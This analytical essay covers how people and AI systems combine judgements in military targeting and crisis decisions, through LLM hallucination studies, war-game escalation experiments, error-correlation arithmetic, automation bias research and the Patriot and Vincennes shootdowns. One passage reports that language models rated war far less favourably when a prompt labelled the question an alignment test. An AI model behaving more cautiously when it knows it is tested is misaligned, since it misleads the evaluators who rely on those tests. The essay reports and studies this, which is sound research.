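Error rates for these platforms are not public. Probasco and colleagues, who reviewed a sample of mostly American products, had no exact information about how each one works. The nearest measured example comes from industry. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gave language models the output of a specialised tool for diagnosing faults in a simulated chemical plant. The tool and the unaided model disagreed in 394 of 1,050 combinations of model and case. The tool was right in 295 of these and the model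 in 99.

When the tool and the model disagreed, trusting the tool would have been right three times out of four. The most common failure was that the model kept its own wrong answer after receiving the correct one. In nine further cases, the combined answer was wrong even though the tool and the unaided model had both been right. Battlefields differ from chemical plants, but the result shows why a buyer should test the whole platform as well as its parts.

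### Language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Dates, place names and references have familiar forms, which the model can reproduce even when its training data doesn't contain the fact. It can therefore produce a convincing reference to a report that doesn't exist.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued that common tests make this worse, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. They compared two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of them, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. An agency that chooses a model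 to draft situation reports should give far more weight to the number of wrong answers than to the number of right ones.

Misattribution is often harder to catch than invention, because the source is real but doesn't support the claim. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. Of these answers, 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, though later versions of the assistants may do better. Answering news questions is fairly close to an analyst's work of summarising a crisis. The study of clinical notes found a similar weakness. Models often identified the right type of error but assigned it to a neighbouring sentence, which physicians rarely did.

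### War games and crisis simulations

Language models can also recommend a course of action, and researchers have tested this by having models play crisis games. These games rarely have a correct answer, so a recommendation that differs from an expert's is not necessarily an error, and a more aggressive one is not necessarily worse.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct comparison with experts, but the models it tested are now old. In the study, 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, advising the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 selected 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

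The results on escalation were mixed. In the first move, the simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. Among teams that started with de-escalation, 65 per cent of human teams turned to aggressive actions in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The margin of error on the human figure is about 15 points, so the difference from GPT-4 may be due to chance.

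The discussions differed more clearly. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, even when the instructions called for debate. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the outcome. A commander who asked one of these models to play a panel of sceptical advisers would have received much the same advice from each.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of university students in four crisis simulations. The models matched between 25 and 54 per cent of the students' choices in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match 17 to 33 per cent, which means that in the second round the models predicted the students' choices about as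 well as chance. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round. The students weren't experts, and the second round had only 45 decisions, so the study can't show whose judgement was better.

Several other 2026 studies had no human players, so they can't show whether models escalate more than people would, but they do show how easily the models' advice changes. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one. A test without deadlines would have been a poor guide to how it plays when time is short, which is when a headquarters is most likely to want help.

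A model can also give different answers to the same question. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so a planner who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is typical. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across the models.

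Small changes in wording, or a change of language, can also alter a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence identifying it as a test of alignment with human values. A model may therefore look more cautious in a safety test labelled as one than it will be in use. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, according to the summary by Jensen and colleagues.

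### What machines do well

The clearest advantage of machines is the volume of work they can do. Google's Open Buildings project used an image model to outline 1.8 billion buildings across Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. A person drawing one outline every ten seconds, without stopping, would need about 570 years.

Image classifiers are also consistent. With fixed parameters and settings, they give the same answer for the same picture every time. Even trained people are less consistent. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90 per cent of their earlier decisions that two prints did or didn't match. Consistency also helps engineers find faults, because they can reproduce an error and test whether they have fixed it. Language models often lack this advantage,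 as the nuclear scenarios show.

Machines are good at comparing images over time, too. People are bad at this when they can't see the change happen. In 1997 Ronald Rensink and colleagues alternated two versions of a photograph, with a brief blank screen between them. Viewers took about 11 seconds on average to notice a change in a less prominent part of the scene. Software can compare two aligned satellite images point by point. ChangeFormer, a neural network from 2022, did this with images of Texan towns taken 5 to 14 years apart. It found 89 per cent of the pixels where buildings had changed, and 92 per cent of the pixels it flagged were correct. The test covered only physical changes to buildings, so it doesn't show how well such software would detect a change in use, such as schoolchildren moving into a barracks that soldiers had left.

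## Calculating the error rate of a person and a machine together

A reviewer who reads the local news may notice a new school that image-comparison software misses. A short calculation shows how many such sites the reviewer and the software together would miss, and how many valid targets they would wrongly question.

In an invented example, a list of 1,000 targets includes 50 civilian sites by mistake, and the task is to find them. A reviewer working alone misses 20 per cent of the 50, or 10 sites. The software misses 15 per cent, or 7.5 sites on average. The reviewer also wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the 950 valid targets (about 48), and the software to 10 per cent (95).

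### The chance that both miss

Suppose a site comes off the list if either of them objects to it. A civilian site then stays on only if both miss it. If their misses are unrelated, the chance of that is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, so 1.5 of the 50 sites slip through on average. If their misses are related, the formula needs a second term:

chance that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here *a* is the person's miss rate, *b* is the machine's, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the chance that both miss if their errors are uncorrelated. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each party's results vary between hits and misses, and *r* determines how much of it to add. With these miss rates the square root is 0.143. At r = 0.5 the chance that both miss rises to 10.1 per cent, so both miss about 5 sites, more than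 three times as many as before.

In this example *r* can't go above 0.84, because the reviewer and the software miss different numbers of sites. At that value the reviewer misses every site the software misses, so the pair misses 7.5 sites, the same number as the software alone. A negative *r* means that each tends to catch what the other misses, and at about −0.21 the pair would miss none.

Errors can be correlated even if the reviewer and the software never see each other's work, because some sites are harder than others. Say that 10 of the 50 civilian sites have only old, blurred images. The reviewer misses 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the other 40, and the software misses 55 and 5 per cent. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 15 per cent. If their misses are unrelated within each group, the expected number of shared misses is 3.3 among the hard sites and 0.2 among the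 easy ones. The total of 3.5 corresponds to an *r* of 0.28. An agency that multiplies the two overall miss rates would expect only 1.5 shared misses.

Some measurements suggest realistic values for *r*. When two parties are equally accurate, *r* equals their error consistency. At the scores of 0.15 to 0.45 measured between people and image models on LAION-C, the pair in this example would let through between 2.6 and 4.7 sites. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reports counts of right and wrong decisions from seven clinical studies. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions with the help of a real AI tool, and the counts imply an *r* of about 0.36. These figures mix misses with false alarms, and none comes from target lists, so they only suggest that assuming an *r* of zero is optimistic.

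The formula also assumes that the reviewer checks every site. Suppose instead the reviewer approves without checking 90 per cent of the sites the software clears, perhaps from overwork or trust in the software, and checks the rest independently. The software wrongly clears 7.5 civilian sites. The reviewer approves 6.75 of them unchecked and misses a fifth of the remaining 0.75, so together they wrongly clear 6.9. An error correlation of about 0.76 would produce the same number.

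This team still misses 31 per cent fewer civilian sites than the reviewer would alone, but only 8 per cent fewer than the software would. Many studies find that people do better with AI advice, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the AI was often more accurate than the people alone, so they could have improved just by always following it.

### Letting either one object, or requiring both

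If either the person or the machine can object to a site, the team catches most of the civilian sites but raises more false alarms than either would alone. If their errors are independent, the chance that neither objects to a valid site is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. The other 14.5 per cent, about 138 valid sites, are held up until someone rechecks them. Adding the civilian sites caught brings the total to about 186 objections, roughly one in four of which is correct.

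The alternative is to remove a site only if both the person and the machine object. That rule removes just 5 valid sites, but it leaves 16 civilian sites on the list, because a correct objection from one has no effect unless the other also objects.

| Arrangement | Civilian sites missed, of 50 | Valid sites held up, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 10 | 48 |
| Software alone | 7.5 | 95 |
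| Either can object, r = 0 | 1.5 | 138 |
| Either can object, r = 0.5 | 5 | 107 |
| Both must object, r = 0 | 16 | 5 |
| Both must object, r = 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| Either can object, but the reviewer approves 90% of cleared sites unchecked | 7 | 99 |

The table uses the same *r* for misses and false alarms, though in practice the values could differ. When either checker can object, correlation increases misses but reduces the number of valid sites held up, because more of the false alarms fall on the same sites. When both must object, it has the opposite effects. In each case, the more the person's and the machine's errors coincide, the more the pair behaves like a single checker.

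If the person's and the machine's errors are independent, the both-must-object rule makes far fewer total errors than the either-can-object rule (about 21 against 139), but it leaves ten times as many civilian sites open to attack. Switching to the either-can-object rule finds 14.5 more civilian sites and delays attacks on 133 more valid targets, or about nine for each additional civilian site found. A commander who would rather recheck nine barracks than strike one school should use that rule. In relief work, where a false alarm may use up the last tents, the same ratio could be too high.

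Which rule works better also depends on the base rate. Campagner and colleagues note that, if every error counts equally, requiring both the person and the machine to object tends to work better when what they are looking for is rare, while accepting an objection from either tends to work better when it is common. In this example, the two rules make the same number of errors when about a third of the list is civilian.

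When a person and a machine agree on something rare, their agreement is much less convincing if they have even a modest tendency to make the same mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5 per cent. If both do, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent. But an error correlation of just 0.2 would reduce that to about 20 per cent, because the two would more often flag the same healthy people.

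### Errors over many steps

A low error rate for each judgement can produce a high error rate for a decision that depends on many of them. Stadelmann gives an example from industrial inspection. A classifier examines a large item as 30 separate image patches and is right about each patch 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 answers are right is 0.95 to the power of 30, or 21.5 per cent. The classifier makes at least one error on the other 78.5 per cent of items. To get 95 per cent of items entirely right, it would need to be right about 99.83 per cent of patches.

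If the errors cluster, for example because one item is badly lit, fewer items will contain an error, but those that do will contain more. The average stays at 1.5 wrong patches per item. Clustering is better if a single wrong patch spoils the result, and worse if the system relies on a majority vote among patches to correct occasional errors.

A human check at each step greatly reduces errors, provided the person and the machine make different ones. A reviewer who catches four in five of the wrong patches, and never changes a right one, lowers the error rate per patch from 5 to 1 per cent and the share of items with an error from 78.5 to 26 per cent. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong patches, because those that are difficult for the machine are also difficult for the person, 53 per cent of items still contain an error.

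If a target list includes 50 civilian sites and each has a 3 per cent chance of being missed by both the person and the machine, letting either party object leaves an average of 1.5 civilian sites on the list. That miss rate assumes that the two parties' errors are independent. If the outcome at each site is also independent of the others, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one civilian site remains. The chance rises to more than 99 per cent if the person's and machine's errors have a correlation of 0.5. A headquarters that wants a good chance of striking no civilian site would need a far lower miss rate per site than either checker can offer.

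### Weighting by confidence

Yes-or-no rules discard useful information. A reviewer who slightly suspects a site is civilian and one who has just seen children in the yard both count as a single objection. The team can do better if the person and the machine each score how civilian every site looks, and software combines the scores.

The strength of a set of scores, *d*, measures how well it separates the two kinds of site. It is the gap between the average score of civilian sites and the average score of valid ones, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, the error rates in the example imply a strength of 2.49 for the reviewer and 2.32 for the software. The best possible weighting of the two then gives:

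combined strength² = (d1² + d2² − 2r·d1·d2) / (1 − r²)

The first two terms add the evidence from each source. They use squares because adding two scores also adds their random noise, although independent noise partly cancels. With r = 0, the combined strength is therefore √(6.18 + 5.37), or 3.40, whereas simple addition would give 4.81. The third term subtracts evidence that the two sources share. Dividing by 1 − r² instead raises the result a little, because comparing two scores that contain the same noise makes it possible to remove some of that noise.

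With *r* = 0.5, the sum is (6.18 + 5.37 − 5.76) / 0.75 = 7.72, which gives a combined strength of 2.78. This *r* is the correlation between the scores for sites of the same kind, and it is usually higher than the correlation between yes-or-no errors. In this example, a score correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between misses.

If the agency sets the threshold so that the team holds up no more valid sites than the reviewer does alone, about 48, the team misses about 2 civilian sites with r = 0, or 6.4 with r = 0.5, while the reviewer alone misses 10. Neither of the yes-or-no rules could reduce misses without adding false alarms. If the agency accepted 138 false alarms, as it had to when either the reviewer or the machine could object, the team using weighted scores would miss about 0.5 of a site with independent errors, compared with 1.5 under that rule.

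#### When a weaker partner adds nothing

The best weights are proportional to d1 − r·d2 for the first source and d2 − r·d1 for the second. The weaker source gets no weight when *r* equals the weaker strength divided by the stronger. Suppose a reviewer has a strength of 2, the software has a strength of 1, and *r* is 0.5. The formula gives (4 + 1 − 2) / 0.75 = 4, and the square root of that is a combined strength of 2. This is the same as the reviewer's strength alone, because the reviewer already has all the useful information that the software contains.

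Beyond that point, more correlation helps. With r = 0.8, the combined strength rises to 2.24, but the weaker source's weight becomes negative. The software then uses the weaker score to estimate and subtract the noise that both sources share, rather than as evidence about the site. This works only if the developers know the correlation precisely. A reviewer who glances at the weaker score and leans towards it will do worse than one who ignores it.

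*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derived a formula of this form and tested its approach on 1,200 photographs, each shown at four levels of distortion. In the test, 145 people and five image models sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The correlation between a person's scores and a model's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two models. One person and one model together were often more accurate than two people or two models, but only when the person and the model were fairly similar in accuracy alone. The weakest model, AlexNet, didn't always help as much as a second person.

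For their theoretical predictions, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a model, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two models. With those values, the reviewer and the software in the target-list example would have a combined strength of 2.95, compared with 2.76 for two equally good reviewers and 2.51 for two copies of similar software. Software with a strength of only 1.96 would help the reviewer as much as a second reviewer would, although working alone at the reviewer's false-alarm rate it would miss 38 per cent of the civilian sites.

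Confidence scores also improved accuracy in the experiment. On the most distorted pictures, the human–model pairs were right 63.6 per cent of the time when the researchers combined only the labels that the person and the model chose. Adding the models' confidence raised this to 70.7 per cent, and adding people's own ratings of low, medium or high confidence raised it to 72.2 per cent. Correcting for the categories that each tended to confuse raised it further, to 74.8 per cent. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort and improves the result, but here a statistical program combined the answers after being trained on pictures with known answers. A person who sees a model's score before deciding may weigh it quite differently.

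Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a model together outperform both a pair of people and a pair of models, not that the person and model outperform the better of the two working alone.

### When a pair can beat its best member

Campagner and colleagues proved when a person and a machine together make fewer errors than either alone, provided the team always accepts an answer on which both agree. The team's answer then differs from the machine's only where the person overrules the machine, so the team beats the machine exactly when those decisions are right more often than wrong. Likewise, the team beats the person exactly when the person's decisions to give way to the machine are right more often than wrong.

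Only three of the seven clinical studies met this standard, including the one in which endoscopists used a real AI tool. When the endoscopists disagreed with the tool, they kept their own answer 1,205 times and were right in 79 per cent of those cases. They switched to the tool's answer 1,367 times and were right in 60 per cent. Their final accuracy was 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when they worked alone and 73 per cent for the tool.

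In a study of knee scans, the errors were much less correlated, but the team still did worse than the system alone. Twelve radiologists classified 120 lesions with advice from a simulated AI system, and the counts imply an error correlation of only 0.04. When the radiologists disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. The team was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the radiologists alone and 80 per cent for the system. Low correlation gives a team more chances to correct errors, but it still has to choose the right answer when its members disagree. The researchers set the simulated system's errors, so the 0.04 doesn't show what a real tool would achieve.

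#### Why good calibration isn't enough

When a person and a machine disagree, following whichever is more confident can lead to more errors than either would make alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer can do worse than the team's worst member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. The theorem also covers averaging and majority voting.

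Another invented list, of 115 sites, shows how this happens. It contains 95 barracks and 20 civilian sites.

| Number of sites | What they are | Person's probability of "barracks" | Machine's probability of "barracks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Barracks | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | Civilian | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | Civilian | 33% | 90% |
| 5 | Barracks | 33% | 33% |

Of the 100 sites to which the person gives 90 per cent, 90 are barracks, and of the 15 to which the person gives 33 per cent, five are. The person is perfectly calibrated, and so is the machine. Each makes 15 errors alone. But if the team follows whichever is more confident, it calls all 20 civilian sites barracks and also gets the five barracks in the last row wrong, for a total of 25 errors. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. If the team had called a site barracks only when both agreed, it would have found all 20 civilian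 sites and made only five errors, but on another list that rule might be the worst. The team can't tell from the probabilities alone which kind of list it has.

The theorem allows one exception. If a calibrated member is completely certain, the others can safely follow, because no further information could change the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. For anything less certain, the team needs either independent errors or a record of how both performed on the same past cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) works out when complementarity is possible for rules that take a weighted average. Each party must have an advantage on some cases, as Peng and colleagues summarise the result. Each party's average accuracy can't show whether this is so.

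#### When nobody knows how good the machine is

A new war or disaster may offer no such record, because nobody yet knows the right answers. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a person can still be sure of benefiting from an AI's numerical predictions. If the person knows exactly how the two sets of predictions relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's predictions helps. If the AI's quality is uncertain, a guaranteed gain from adding its signal requires:

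γ < δ × (share of the person's signal that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, meaning the extent to which they go wrong in the same direction, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40 per cent of the variation in the person's signal is noise, γ must be below 0.2 to guarantee that the AI will help. For a better analyst, with 20 per cent noise, the limit falls to 0.1, so the guarantee is harder to achieve with a more skilled person. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any reliable link between the AI's signal and the truth is enough.

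Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For the outcomes of 43 social-science experiments, the errors correlated at 0.216, and using a deliberately cautious rule to combine the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 per cent. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the errors correlated at 0.963 and combining the forecasts did not measurably help. The human forecasts there had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the error from always answering 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, so this dataset may be a poor guide to other forecasts. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 on the experiments. None of the other prompts made the correlation negative on either dataset.

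Even when the AI offers something new, a person can lose the benefit by counting shared evidence twice. Amin and colleagues modelled someone who treats the AI's advice as independent although both have used some of the same information. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, so if the AI draws on ten reports and the analyst has read six of them, the overlap is 0.6. In this model, the advice always improves the person's estimates when the overlap is below 0.5, but above that a weak AI makes them worse, because the harm from double counting exceeds the value of the few new reports.

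A stronger AI can overcome this, but once it is good enough, the person's double counting makes the combined answer worse than the AI's own. In one version of the model, the person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew at the start. With an overlap of 0.67, a person advised by the AI does better than either would alone only if the AI's evidence is between about 68 and 110 per cent as informative as the person's. Above an overlap of 0.75, this never happens, however good the AI is. If the person could separate the new reports from the ones already read, the advice would always help, so a list of the AI's sources could be more useful to an analyst than a more accurate AI.

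## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An analyst with a full list of the software's sources still has to decide whether to take its advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy warrants.

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came. Approving a strike because software has labelled a school a barracks is an error of commission. A relief analyst makes an error of omission by not phoning people in a valley that a damage map wrongly shows as intact.

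Algorithm aversion can be just as dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy jet. When a catapult launches the jet from an aircraft carrier, the jet's computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely.

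A single bad decision doesn't prove either bias. If software is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who has no other evidence and follows it when it is wrong has been unlucky. To show bias, a researcher has to know how accurate the advice usually is and what else the reviewer could have checked.

### Why reducing one need not reduce the other

When a person and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A person who accepts the machine's wrong advice therefore gives up a right answer, while rejecting its right advice leaves the person's wrong answer in place.

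Suppose a reviewer and a software tool disagree about 100 sites, and the software is right about 60 of them. If the reviewer switches to the software's answer half the time, at random, they follow wrong advice on 20 sites and reject right advice on 30. After a warning not to trust the software too much, the reviewer switches only a fifth of the time. They now follow wrong advice on 8 sites but reject right advice on 48, so total errors rise from 50 to 56.

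To accept less wrong advice and also reject less right advice, a reviewer has to get better at telling the two apart. A reviewer who accepted 80 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice would make 20 errors in 100 decisions. Reviewers can also reduce just one of these errors. Someone who learns to spot outdated images, for example, will reject more of the advice that relies on them but will be no more likely to accept good advice.

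Making the software more accurate can increase automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors, so the team is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. An upgrade then halves the software's error rate, but the reviewer now sees so few errors that he or she catches only a fifth of them. The team's error rate falls by only a fifth, to 4 per cent.

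Experiments suggest that professionals risk accepting wrong advice from AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with better AI read job applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI. It also describes a 2023 study in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received wrong suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. More experienced radiologists were also affected, but less so.

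### Identifying aircraft with advice

The largest experiment on these biases in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It surveyed 9,000 members of the public, 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They learned to tell the two apart by features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

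Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and the pictures hid part of the aircraft. After most answers they received a recommendation, either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right.

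People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge use it about as much as they should.

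That is plausible, but these percentages measure switching, not error. The most knowledgeable people may have resisted only bad advice, or they may have ignored good advice too. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to change their answers. Only 25 people answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI fully correctly, so the top of the scale probably contains few experts.

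#### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues looked at errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the visible parts of the aircraft.

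Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include the trials in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible.

The researchers also analysed the wrong-advice trials alone, using a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (with a margin of error of about four percentage points) and civilians 18.2 per cent (about three points). These higher figures are the better starting point for a commander estimating how often an officer would follow a bad recommendation.

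Cadets switched answers less often in general, which could by itself explain their lower rate. The published counts suggest that they were also better at telling right advice from wrong. If half of the counted trials came with right advice, as the random assignment implies, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. Civilians switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. These are rough estimates, and the cadets' numbers are small.

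The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of all counted trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They had expected cadets to do better, and they conclude that reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. The arithmetic of the two biases supports that conclusion, but these percentages are weak evidence for it.

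Only about half of the trials came with right advice, so 45 per cent of the total is about nine in ten of the trials in which participants could reject right advice. The totals are also about as large as the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they probably include rounds in which participants kept a right answer that already matched the advice, which isn't rejection. Including these rounds probably inflates the cadets' figure more, because cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. Cadets may well have been less averse to AI advice than the civilians.

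Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested. The description hardly affected the civilians. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is honest, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who respond to such descriptions depend on the people who do the testing.

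The study can't show why the cadets did better, because the two groups differed in several ways. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but the regression showed no link between a participant's background in AI and following wrong advice. West Point also selects its students. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one American academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

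The survey's results are harder to apply to a war, because the cadets were students working for a few bonus marks and nobody died when they were wrong. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to change their answers in rounds without advice. It therefore can't show how often an officer would overlook an outdated target file because the software raised no alert.

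### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two accidental shootdowns by US air defences show how these errors can occur in combat. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world.

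The battery challenged the aircraft by radio, but the Tornado's transponder did not send the expected code, probably because of a fault. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had not focused on false alarms, and they lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. They fired in self-defence. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

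On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre writes that the order was only to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They add that the units routinely defaulted to the automatic settings. People relied on the Patriot more than its accuracy warranted, but blaming only the crews would be unfair. The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, and the crew had little evidence against the computer's label. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when staff trust a system too much because they are following standard procedures, the fault lies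 with the organisation's leaders rather than with a biased operator.

#### Whether the Vincennes system had identified the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

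The official inquiry contradicts that claim. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The first label for the contact was "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew, who had no correct identification to reject, changed it to F-14, an Iranian fighter.

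Crowe's verdict that Aegis performed as designed deserves some caution, because the Navy had an interest in defending an expensive new system. But that same interest would have given the Navy a strong reason to mention a correct identification if Aegis had made one.

The claim that the system had identified an airliner may have grown out of true reports about its data. Crowe wrote that the sensor data were accurate, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988, from leaked findings, that the sailors had misread them. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history for the US Navy, adds that the ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing and that its equipment picked up the civilian transponder signal. Somebody still had to conclude from these data that the aircraft was an airliner.

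The crew drew the wrong conclusion for several reasons. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator had set his equipment to listen at the airport's range, and it stayed at that range as the airliner flew away. It picked up a military signal, most likely from an F-14 on the ground, and he attributed the signal to the airliner. The airliner's civilian signal didn't rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft used it too. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the times had to be converted between time zones and the flight was 27 minutes late.

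The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, William Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide. The crew sent ten radio warnings, but none on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using for much of the flight. Shortly before Rogers gave the order to fire, the crew told him that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing.

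Crowe called this by far the most puzzling of the mistakes, and the investigators could not explain it. According to Cox, Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, but the computer had moved the airliner to another number and given 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. The answer he received correctly described the jet, not the airliner. If Cox is right, the system helped to mislead the crew even though its measurements were accurate.

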